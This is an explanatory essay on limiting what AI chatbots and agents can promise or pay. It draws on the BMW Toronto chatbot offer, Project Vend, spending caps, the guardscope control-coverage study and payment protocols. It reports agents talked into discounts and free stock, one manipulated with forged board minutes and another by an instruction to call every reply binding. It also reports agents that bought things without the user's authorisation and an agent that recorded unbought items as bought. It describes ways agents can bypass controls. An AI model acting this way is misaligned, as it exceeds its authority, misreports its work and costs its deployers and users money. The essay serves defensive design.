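The theorem also doesn't imply any particular error rate. Real chatbots limit the length of their answers, so the number of possible answers is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, though finding it may be impractical. Even without a length limit, the average error can be arbitrarily small. For example, a guard could pass only the answers on a long list known to be acceptable. It would never pass a forbidden answer, and if the list covered 99.9% of what the chatbot produces, it would wrongly block at most one answer in a thousand. For an undecidable policy, no general method can compile every such list, but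 a good guard for a particular chatbot remains possible. Cossio surveys a related theorem that any computable language model must hallucinate on some questions. Its proof constructs a set of correct answers specifically to differ from the model's, so it doesn't predict how often a shop's chatbot will misstate a returns period.

A low average error rate gives little protection against someone who searches for wording that gets through. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy about meaning set a tolerated error rate and specify the kinds of use and attacker it assumes. An error rate measured under those conditions is much more useful to a deployer than a supplier's promise that a chatbot will never mislead anyone.

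Exact enforcement is easier for actions. Software that observes each action and can stop it can enforce a ban on specified actions perfectly, whereas no guard can determine from the text of an arbitrary computer program whether the program will ever do something harmful. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such service, which compares each of an agent's tool calls with the company's rules and blocks violations. Greenlight runs outside the agent, so the agent can't change the rules. Before adopting a new rule, the company can see which recorded calls the rule would have blocked. The service was still in preview in December 2026. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies.

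## The BMW Toronto buy-back offer and limits on what a chatbot may promise

A tool call is a definite action that software can block, but a chatbot can also commit its deployer to a payment in an ordinary sentence. The Miami Herald's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* reports that a chatbot called Quinn nearly did this in 2026 at BMW Toronto, a dealership that operates independently of the carmaker.

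Zack Giacomelli bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership in 2023. When the car was back there with an expensive fault, he asked whether the dealer would buy it from him. According to *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026), which draws on a CBC News report, the chatbot, Quinn, texted him some questions and then offered C$27,162.79. This was exactly what he owed on his car loan. Carscoops reports that Quinn never identified itself as AI, and Giacomelli thought he was texting an employee.

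Giacomelli asked for a little more. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that he asked for C$28,500, while The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports C$28,000. Quinn replied that the amount sounded reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, and suggested they "lock in today at 3:30". Moments later a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer and said the dealer would pay at most C$20,000. The dealership reinstated the C$27,162.79 offer after CBC News contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted.

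The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the dealer's offer. The dealer had intended Quinn only to relay offers that employees had worked out. Employees will now present all such offers themselves, and the dealer will tell customers clearly when they are dealing with AI.

In a better-known case from December 2023, a technology worker named Chris Bakke told the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer, to agree with anything a customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then asked to buy a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV that cost more than $50,000, for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. After Bakke posted the exchange online, the dealer took the chatbot down and did not sell him the car.

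Neither dispute produced a ruling, so any view of who would have won rests on general contract law.

### Offer, counteroffer and acceptance

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer shows willingness to be bound by definite terms once the other side accepts. Courts in Canada and the United States ask how a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood the words, whatever the company privately intended. Quinn named a particular car and a price to the cent, so its message was probably an offer. A message such as "We usually pay around C$27,000, subject to inspection" would have been only an invitation to negotiate.

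The more detailed accounts say that Giacomelli responded with a counteroffer. Under a rule that goes back to the English case of Hyde v Wrench (1840), a counteroffer ends the original offer, so he could no longer accept the C$27,162.79 unless the dealer renewed it. Jalopnik assumes that he still could. A question such as "Could you go any higher?" would have left the offer open, so a court would want to see the exact text messages. The Miami Herald instead reports that he accepted the first offer, which would have made a contract on the spot.

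It is also doubtful that Quinn accepted the higher figure. Its reply, "Sounds reasonable", suggests acceptance, but it also sent the figure to the team, which suggests otherwise. Edelstein writes that a lawyer CBC consulted thought it was reasonable to believe an agreement was in place, because Quinn had arranged a meeting to lock it in. But if the price was still under discussion, there was probably no contract yet. Giacomelli's position is strongest if Quinn's last message renewed the first offer while the team considered the higher figure. Even then, he had to accept before the salesperson phoned, because a company can usually withdraw an offer until someone accepts it.

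The customer's legal position was weaker than most of the coverage suggests. Jalopnik and The Autopian both cite the Air Canada decision as a sign that the law was on his side. That decision makes it hard for a dealer to deny responsibility for what its chatbot says, but it was about careless information and doesn't settle whether Quinn and Giacomelli had made a contract. Under a contract, he could have claimed the value of the promise, about C$7,163 if he then sold the car elsewhere for C$20,000. A claim for negligent misrepresentation covers only what a customer loses by relying on the statement, and he learned of the mistake within moments.

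For the Tahoe, the formal steps of a contract look clearer, since Bakke proposed a price and the chatbot agreed to it. Even a price of one dollar can be enough for a contract, because courts do not usually ask whether a price is fair. But the claim fails on the objective test, because nobody who has just told a program to agree with everything could reasonably take its agreement as the dealer's decision to sell.

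### Internal limits and apparent authority

Shadbolt's explanation amounts to saying that Quinn exceeded its authority. With a human employee, that argument fails if the company has led customers to believe that the employee has the power to make the deal. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Suppose a dealer privately tells its used-car manager never to pay more than C$15,000. If the manager agrees to pay C$18,000 to a customer who has no reason to know of the limit, the dealer has to pay.

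Software is not a legal person, so strictly speaking it can't be anyone's representative. But a court can reach the same result by treating the chatbot's message as the dealer's own, much as the Hamm court treated Aesthetify's chatbot answers as the company's own conduct. BMW Toronto let Quinn use a human-sounding name, ask about the car, quote a price and book the appointment. Its internal rule that Quinn should only relay employees' offers would not have helped the dealer, because Giacomelli didn't know about it. If he had known, he would have had even more reason to trust the figure, since he would have assumed an employee had approved it.

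The same doctrine, apparent authority, helps Bakke very little because it protects a reasonable belief, and Bakke knew that the "binding offer" wording came from Bakke's own instructions.

A limit on a chatbot's authority can matter if the customer sees it in time. A line next to the figure, such as "This is an estimate, and only a manager can make an offer", would make it much harder to argue that the figure was an offer. A clause deep in the website's terms is weaker, especially if the chatbot then proposes to lock in a deal. Disclosing that Quinn was AI would have been fairer to Giacomelli. But it wouldn't by itself have told him that Quinn couldn't set a price, since people buy train tickets from machines and expect the railway to honour them.

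### Mistakes that the customer should have noticed

A company that offers the wrong price by mistake usually has to honor it once the customer accepts. The main exception is when the customer knew of the mistake or, in many courts, should have known. In Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com (2005), a Singapore case, an online shop priced laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The Court of Appeal held that the buyers had known of the mistake and could not enforce the sales.

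The dealer would probably have struggled to show that Giacomelli knew or should have known the offer was a mistake. Quinn's figure was about 36% above what the dealer was willing to pay, which is a large error, but a private owner may have little idea what a dealer would pay for a five-year-old car with a serious fault. The figure matched the loan balance, but Quinn had presented the offer as a way to clear the loan, with "no money owing, and no cash back", as The Autopian quotes it, and a seller could easily take that for a normal arrangement. Giacomelli also tried to get more, which suggests that he saw this as an ordinary negotiation.

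California law is more favorable to sellers. In Donovan v. RRL Corp. (2001), a newspaper's error led a dealer to advertise a used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995, and a customer who didn't know about the error tried to buy it. The state's Supreme Court found that there was a contract but let the dealer cancel it, because enforcing a price 32% too low would have been unconscionable. A California dealer that made Quinn's mistake would have a decent chance with the same argument. The dealer in the Tahoe case would hardly need it, because a one-dollar price for a new SUV is an obvious error, and the customer had caused it himself.

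It is less clear whose mistake a court should examine when software chose the words. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this question in Quoine v B2C2 (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The judges looked at what the programmer knew and believed, because the programs did only what the programmer had set them to do. No programmer decided what Quinn would offer, so the natural substitute is what the dealer believed Quinn would do. Instructions, test results and logs from before the dispute would be better evidence of that belief than a manager's later explanation.

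### Statutes on contracts made by software

Deployers cannot get out of a chatbot's deal just because no employee approved it. Nearly every US state, including California, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999). Under the Act, a person and an "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts or responds without a person's review, can form a contract. Ontario, where BMW Toronto is, has a similar rule in its Electronic Commerce Act, 2000.

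Under these statutes, a contract can arise this way, but ordinary contract law determines whether Quinn's words were an offer and whether a mistake excuses the dealer. Both statutes also have a special rule on errors, which protects a person who makes a mistake when dealing with a program but not a company whose own program makes one. For example, a customer who types 11 instead of 1 can get out of the order if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the customer reports it promptly, among other conditions.

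The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. It makes the party that uses an automated system, such as a company with a chatbot, responsible for what the system does, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it *and* the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

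BMW Toronto would probably fail both conditions. A misquoted figure is a foreseeable error for a chatbot that relays prices, and Giacomelli did not know he was dealing with software. Bakke's case clearly meets the knowledge condition. It is debatable whether the Chevrolet dealer should have expected someone to manipulate its chatbot, but the dealer could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

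### Letting other software set the price

A private limit does little to protect the deployer once the customer has the message, so the deployer needs to enforce it before the message goes out. One way is to have the model collect the facts and a separate pricing service compute the amount, then allow the chatbot to state only that amount. Any amount outside a set range goes to an employee.

For a used car, the service might start from the expected resale price and subtract the costs and the dealer's margin:

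offer = resale price − repairs − preparation − margin

With invented figures of C$27,500, C$5,000, C$500 and C$2,000, the offer is C$20,000. The formula leaves out the loan balance because the owner's debt doesn't affect the car's value. The service saves an offer record with the car's identification number, the amount and an expiry time. The table shows how such a system would handle Quinn's figure, assuming that an independent price guide also values the car at C$20,000.

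| Step | Rule | Effect on C$27,162.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect facts | Every figure goes into a labelled field | The software stores it as the loan balance |
| Compute the price | The service ignores the loan balance | The service returns C$20,000 |
| Check the range | Offers more than 10% from the guide value go to staff | A manager sees it if someone has entered it as the offer |
| Write the message | Software inserts the amount from the offer record and blocks any other | The customer never receives it as an offer |
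| Book the closing appointment | The booking tool requires a valid offer record | The tool refuses the booking |

Which control would have stopped the error depends on how the employee miscommunicated. If the employee gave Quinn the correct loan balance and Quinn treated it as an offer, the pricing service would have ignored the balance and the message step would have blocked it. If the employee entered the balance in the offer field, the range check would have caught it, because C$27,162.79 is far above the range of C$18,000 to C$22,000. A check that only confirmed that the number appeared somewhere in the customer's file would have let it through, because the number was the real loan balance, mislabelled as an offer.

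The design can miss promises of money that don't include a figure. Software that looks for dollar amounts would pass "Bring the car in and you'll owe nothing on the loan", which is worth C$27,162.79 to Giacomelli. The deployer therefore also needs a classifier that recognises commitments, such as "it's a deal" or "we'll match any price", and holds them back unless an offer record supports them. It also needs a rule for counteroffers, and the safest is to send a prepared reply stating that an employee will decide and whether the first offer remains open in the meantime.

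Wrong facts can also produce a wrong price that looks properly authorised. If the model records 40,000 kilometres when the customer wrote 140,000, the service will overvalue the car. The offer record should list the facts used to set the price, and the message should make the offer conditional on an inspection.

Discounts at the imaginary online shop work the same way. Suppose customers talk its chatbot into 100 discounts a day, each 50% off a $90 order. That costs the shop $4,500 a day. A 10% ceiling in the discount software reduces the cost to $900 a day. If the shop gives discounts only for late deliveries, the software can also check the delivery date, which would remove most of the remaining cost.

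BMW Toronto chose a simpler remedy by reserving offers for employees. This makes sense for rare, expensive deals. If an employee paid C$30 an hour spends ten minutes on each offer, the review costs C$5 and pays for itself if it prevents one C$7,000 error in every 1,400 offers. But an employee's miscommunication started the Quinn episode, so a dealer would still benefit from an automatic range check on what its staff enter. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026), an editorial about the case, calls for limits on chatbots' authority and human approval of binding offers. It also points out that dealers' own used-car managers often overpay.

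### Claude as a shopkeeper

A pricing service leaves the model very little discretion. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which the AI company gave its model Claude much more. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and used the chat application Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

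In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, customers talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to an expensive tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up almost all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic reports that the steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and pricing them below cost, because Claudius had quoted prices without researching them.

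The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could take payment before ordering. Anthropic also added a second agent, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and not to set any price that left a margin below 50%.

Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both lost the entire price, whereas a discount usually loses only part of it. A deployer that limits discounts but not refunds may also see refunds rise, so a limit should cover everything an agent can give away.

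Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic doubts that Seymour, the CEO, helped, partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made several at once and also upgraded the model, while customers were tiring of asking for deals.

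Some promises were unrelated to the price list. An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour was ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. A colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A list of the kinds of contract the agent may make would have caught this, but a minimum margin would not have.

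Customers who tried harder got much more out of Claudius. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal ran both versions in its newsroom for three weeks. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The limit applied only to what it bought, so it didn't stop Claudius from giving the stock away. One journalist persuaded the first version to hold a free-for-all after more than 140 messages. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, according to the Journal's account, which To Vima republished.

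The second version, with Seymour in charge, refused such requests for a while. Then a journalist produced a forged company document and minutes of an imaginary board meeting that suspended Seymour's powers and all profit-making sales. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Seymour's approval depended on another model's judgment, and the forged documents fooled that model too. Checkout software that rejected any price below cost would have blocked the free sales regardless of the documents.

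Newer agents seem harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an agent from Andon Labs that bought supplies for a conference held by the magazine Fortune. An editor sent it a forged letter on hotel letterhead, and it refused the request. But when it had to handle dozens of orders at once, it lost track of several and recorded items as bought when they were not. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that the original vending machine now does so well that he doubts humans could do much better. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and neither he nor the article gives figures for discounts.

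Customers at a San Francisco shop that Andon runs with an AI manager try to barter with it more consistently than they do anything else, according to a cashier quoted in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Andon's latest experiment offers little evidence on how current models respond to haggling, because the agents had hardly any customers to bargain with. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to only 12 sales.

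## Payment mandates and spending caps for AI agents

If an AI agent handles money, the deployer has to enforce limits on it in software outside the model, so that no customer can persuade the agent to exceed them.

### How a spending cap works

Suppose the imaginary shop lets its chatbot pay refunds of up to US$200 each and US$5,000 a day in total. The model sends a request, such as "refund order 1182, $90", to a payment service, which runs these checks:

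| Check | The shop's rule | If the request fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The request comes from the refund agent, and the signed-in customer placed the order | Refuse |
| Payee | The money goes back to the card that paid for the order | Refuse |
| Amount | The refund is at most $200 | Ask an employee |
| Frequency | The customer has had fewer than three refunds this month | Ask an employee |
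| Daily total | Today's refunds, including this one, come to at most $5,000 | Ask an employee |

If the request passes, the service reserves the $90 by counting it towards the daily total before paying. It then submits the payment to the payment processor. If the payment fails, the service releases the reservation. If no reply arrives, it should keep the reservation until it confirms the outcome, because the payment may have gone through.

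Retries are another risk, since a service that gets no response and resends a payment request may pay twice. The usual protection is to send the same reference number with each retry, so the payment processor can recognise the repeat. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a technical standard for purchases through ChatGPT, uses such a number and treats a request that reuses it with different details as an error.

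### Split and simultaneous requests

The $200 cap does little by itself. If a customer talks the agent into a $600 refund, the agent can send three requests for $200, and each one passes. The daily cap should still limit the loss to $5,000 a day. Limiting total refunds on an order to what the customer paid for it would stop many splits much earlier.

The daily cap can also fail if the service doesn't reserve money. Suppose it has paid out $4,800 today when two requests for $200 arrive at once. The software checks each request against the $4,800 total and approves both, because each alone would bring the total to exactly $5,000. The shop has now paid $5,200. If 50 such requests arrived at once, all of them could pass, bringing the total to $14,800.

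Reserving the amount prevents this only if the database checks the total and adds the reservation in one indivisible step. The first request then raises the total to $5,000, and the service sends the other 49 to an employee.

Separate budgets can weaken a cap too. The payments company Dakota lets customers limit how much an agent can pay each payee over a given period. Each new payee adds another budget, so 20 payees with $500 each would let the agent spend $10,000. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee. The shop needs the same kind of ceiling on its combined refunds, store credits and discounts.

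### The largest loss before someone notices

With a working daily cap, the largest loss is

daily cap × number of daily allowances the agent can use before someone stops it

If the shop's $5,000 daily cap resets at midnight, a faulty agent could pay out $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. If the fault starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and an employee notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent could have used four daily allowances and lost $20,000. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period, rather than to each calendar day, would reduce the maximum loss to $15,000.

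An alert reduces the loss further. Suppose the service alerts an employee when the day's refunds reach $2,500, the employee needs up to an hour to react, and the service allows at most ten refunds an hour. If the fault begins and ends on the same day,

largest loss = alert level + refunds per hour × cap per refund × hours to react = $2,500 + 10 × $200 × 1 = $4,500

Most of that remaining loss comes from the alert level, so lowering it would help more than a faster employee would. But a lower level would also trigger more alerts on days when nothing is wrong.

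The cap can also delay refunds for honest customers. At $90 per refund, $5,000 covers about 55 refunds, and once a faulty agent has used up the money, every genuine refund has to wait for an employee. A sensible starting cap is slightly above the total of the shop's genuine refunds on a busy day, so a shop with many returns has to accept a larger maximum loss.

### Payments that bypass the check

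These calculations assume that every payment goes through the service. The *guardscope* study (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) measured which of an agent's actions a control checks.

The researchers listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect. For example, the model can call a tool over the internet, and it may also be able to start a background program or schedule a task for later. A control can check only the paths that pass through the place where it is installed. The researchers worked out which paths could be checked in each of eight set-ups, including one with no control, and then tested all eight.

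Each test replayed the same 15 actions from a script instead of using a live model, so that every run was identical. A sensor in the operating system recorded what happened, and the researchers' software compared this with the control's log. Before each test, the researchers checked that the control was working by confirming that it refused a forbidden action. The table gives the results for three of the set-ups. Some of the counts are inferred from the published description.

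| Where the control is | Paths it should always check (of 15) | Test actions checked | Blocked by other means | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway for all tool calls, with other network connections blocked | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent's own permission system, plus a gateway for remote tools | 5 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| The core of the operating system | 13 | 7 | 0 | 8 |

The control in the operating system should have checked the most actions, but the product the researchers tested monitored only certain kinds of events, so it missed all seven tool calls and one network message. The permission system checked only the seven tool calls. Together the two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers didn't test that combination. They recommend combining controls at different levels, and found that most existing products work at one of the levels with narrower coverage.

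If a refund agent can run programs and read the secret key that the payment processor accepts, it can contact the processor directly and bypass the $200 cap. Of the set-ups with a control, only the one with the control in the operating system checked certain kinds of action, including access to stored credentials. The shop should therefore keep the key in the payment service, where the agent cannot read it, so that the processor rejects the agent's direct requests.

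The tests covered only four of the 15 paths, and "checked" doesn't mean the control made the right decision. The tests also used general-purpose agents with access to a computer, while a customer-service chatbot that has three tools and can't run programs has far fewer ways around a check.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The shop controls its own refund agent, but its customers may also send agents to buy things. When they do, the shop, the customer's bank and the company that runs the agent each see only part of the transaction. The shop can't tell whether the customer wanted the item, and the bank can't see what the customer told the agent.

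Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to solve this with mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. More than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version had three mandates, for the user's intent, the final basket and the payment. The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. The Checkout Mandate is for the merchant and covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate is for the companies that handle the money.

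A mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has not found yet, and a closed mandate approves one particular purchase. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a certain coat if the price drops to $200 or less. The agent turns this request into limits. A "trusted surface", a screen run by software that is not allowed to use a language model, shows the user the limits and collects the user's signature. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

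When the price falls to $199, the merchant signs a description of the basket, and the agent signs closed mandates for it. The merchant checks the basket against the user's limits. The credential provider, the company that holds the user's card details, checks the payment against those limits and then releases a payment credential. AP2 requires ordinary code, rather than a language model, to do these checks. If the user is present at the checkout, open mandates aren't needed because the user can approve the final basket directly.

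AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a very similar sample, which permits a payment of up to $200 to one merchant within an hour. The agent then pays $199. A mandate can also set a total budget, a range of dates and a maximum number of payments.

In a dispute, each record proves something different:

| Record | Who signs it | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Basket | The merchant | Which goods the merchant offered, and at what price |
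| Open mandates | The user, or the agent's provider | Which limits the user approved in advance |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The user or the agent's provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | That the signer approved this basket |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The same as for the closed Checkout Mandate | That the signer approved this amount, payee and payment method |
| Receipts | The merchant and the payment companies | Whether they accepted or rejected the mandates |

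The mandates contain a short code computed from the basket. Changing the price or the goods would change the code, so any later alteration can be detected. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, also requires the Checkout Mandate to include the merchant's signature on the terms.

The user's signature is the weak point, because AP2 lets merchants and banks accept a trusted agent provider's signature instead. In the sample, the key that signs the open mandate is labeled as an agent provider's. A bank that accepts such a mandate relies on the provider's assurance that the user approved the limits, and the provider may have a strong interest in how a dispute about the agent's actions is resolved.

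Simultaneous payments could together exceed the budget limit. Under AP2, whoever checks the budget adds each payment to a running total after approving it, with no stated requirement to reserve the money first. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt failed, but it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful credential provider will reserve the money itself. The documentation also defines the maximum payment in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A developer who mixed up dollars and cents would set a cap 100 times too high or too low.

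AP2 doesn't specify how an agent should turn a request into limits, and many misunderstandings will happen at this step. In an example by the researcher Aashis Luitel in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, and the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy. Both records are accurate, but neither connects the charge to the task. Luitel suggests that the user approve a structured version of the task before the agent starts. For the shirt, this version would allow 15 minutes of searching and no purchases.

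### Payment tokens and the Mastercard scheme

OpenAI and Stripe use a simpler method. Their Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the seller a payment token in place of the buyer's card number. OpenAI's specification limits the token to a single use, for one merchant and one checkout, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes the first version of such a token, which the agent can cancel at any time. The seller may also receive estimates of the risk that the card is stolen or that the buyer will dispute the charge. The sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows $10 within 24 hours and records how much of that the seller has taken.

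A token is very good at stopping a seller, or a thief who steals the token, from charging more than the agreed price, but it protects much less against the agent's own mistakes. Stripe instructs the agent to set the maximum to the transaction total, so if the agent chooses the wrong coat for $180, the token allows a $180 charge. An AP2 mandate is better evidence of what the user wanted because it contains limits that the user approved before the agent chose anything.

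Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is closer to AP2. It is designed to let users authorise and control what agents do for them, and to give everyone involved in a payment the same record of the user's intent to rely on. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced in April that Google and Mastercard had contributed both systems to its work on a common standard. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group responsible for payments. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two systems as a foundation that the alliance's members will evaluate and develop, so the final standard may differ from either.

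Stripe's tokens are further along, but still seem to be in preview. Stripe's guide describes the preview as private, while *Shared Payment Tokens*, by the billing company Lago, describes it as public. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that the lenders Affirm and Klarna adopted the tokens in March 2026. The payment processor Worldpay offers its own version of the OpenAI tokens, but without 3DS, a step in which the card issuer asks the buyer to confirm the payment. The omission is a serious drawback in Europe, where the law requires strong authentication for most online card payments.

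### What Dots can buy

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its first attempt to let people buy things inside ChatGPT, in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). On November 13, 2026, it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, pay with a user's card. The agent never has access to the card details, and every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The service started with Pro subscribers in the United States.

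ChatGPT Wallet relies mainly on the user's approval rather than a budget. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that users review the items and the total, choose a card and confirm with a method such as a fingerprint or face scan. AP2 works similarly when the user is present. This approval step would stop an agent from buying the shirt in Luitel's example, provided the user reads the screen before confirming. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and spending limits will matter much more if Dots begin to buy things on their own.

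Sellers' fraud filters often treat automated shoppers as suspicious and can block legitimate purchases. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, warns that these filters may reject payments from the wallet.

### Losses in 2025 and 2026

No systematic public count of money lost by agents seems to exist, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying. A $200 cap would not have stopped the purchase, but a payment system that required a mandate would have, because Fowler hadn't authorised any purchase.

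In March 2025, an attacker broke into the control panel of AIXBT, an AI agent that posted about cryptocurrency and had its own digital wallet, and made the agent send about 55 ether, then worth about $106,000. To limit the loss, the wallet needed a spending cap that nobody could change or bypass from that panel.

The other documented losses mostly come from experiments, such as the Wall Street Journal's vending machine and Andon Labs' 15 businesses. Companies rarely have a reason to publish their agents' mistakes, so actual losses are probably higher than the documented ones.

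### Who pays for an unauthorised or mistaken payment

Payment law protects consumers well against theft, but it is rather poorly suited to cases where an AI agent misunderstands its instructions. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". In the United States, they also depend on the kind of card (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

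For debit cards, a federal rule called Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for transfers that someone else starts without the consumer's authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. A consumer who loses a card and tells the bank within two business days of noticing is liable for at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500, and a consumer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more. But under the rule's official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to another person is liable for what that person spends, even beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank to stop that person. A bank could argue that this exception also applies to someone who connects a card to an agent, and the consumer could reply that it covers only people, not software. Fowler would also have had difficulty showing that the purchase brought him no benefit, since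 he received the eggs.

Regulation Z limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. A charge does not count as unauthorised if the buyer had apparent authority, and an agent with access to the account may well have appeared authorised to the shop. However, credit card customers can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Someone who refuses to accept an item the agent bought therefore has an argument that a debit card customer lacks.

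Neither rule makes the AI company pay the consumer, though a New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS thinks AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This seems fair because the provider is in the best position to prevent the mistake.

In the European Union, the Payment Services Directive of 2015 treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Consumers can lose up to €50 if a thief uses their card, and more if they were grossly negligent or committed fraud. The bank's record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove consent. The EU institutions reached a political agreement on a replacement for the directive in November 2025, but the existing rules apply until it takes effect.

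The directive also entitles payers to a refund of a payment they authorised if the payment went through the seller, the payer did not agree to an exact amount, and the seller charged more than the payer could reasonably have expected. An open mandate meets the second condition because it leaves the amount open. But a user who approved a limit of €200 would struggle to argue that a charge of €199 was unexpected.

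European consumers often have an easier remedy, because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Returning an unwanted shirt may cost them only the postage. The exceptions include perishable goods, such as eggs.

AP2 has no legal force of its own and doesn't determine who bears a loss, but a mandate could be evidence for either side. If an agent pays $250 under a $200 mandate, the record shows that the merchant or the payment company approved something it should have refused, and the user has a strong case. If the agent buys the wrong coat for $199, the record shows that the payment was within limits the user approved, and the user's case is weaker than it would have been without a mandate. Users should therefore set narrow limits with early expiry dates, although this makes the agent less useful.

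The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would improve the evidence by generally requiring agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require the kind of records missing from the shirt dispute, which would connect the user's request to the retailer's and the payment company's data.

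The imaginary shop is worse off in two ways. If a customer's agent buys the wrong coat and the customer successfully disputes the charge, the shop usually loses the payment. Under OpenAI's specification, the merchant and its payment processor handle refunds and disputed charges. If the shop's own agent refunds the wrong person, consumer protection rules don't help, because the shop is a business and its own software made the payment. The shop can ask for the money back as a payment made by mistake, but few companies would sue over $90.

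### Wrong payments within the limits

A spending cap doesn't stop a chatbot from making false statements, because sending one spends no money. Even with a refund cap of zero, the imaginary shop's chatbot would still send all 200 wrong answers each day.

Small mistakes also get past a spending cap. Suppose the shop's agent sends one $90 refund a day to a customer who never returned the goods. Each refund is well under the $200 cap and the daily total looks normal, but the shop loses $32,850 in a year. To catch this, the shop has to compare its refunds with the warehouse's records of returned goods. The payment service could make this check before paying, as one more exact rule.

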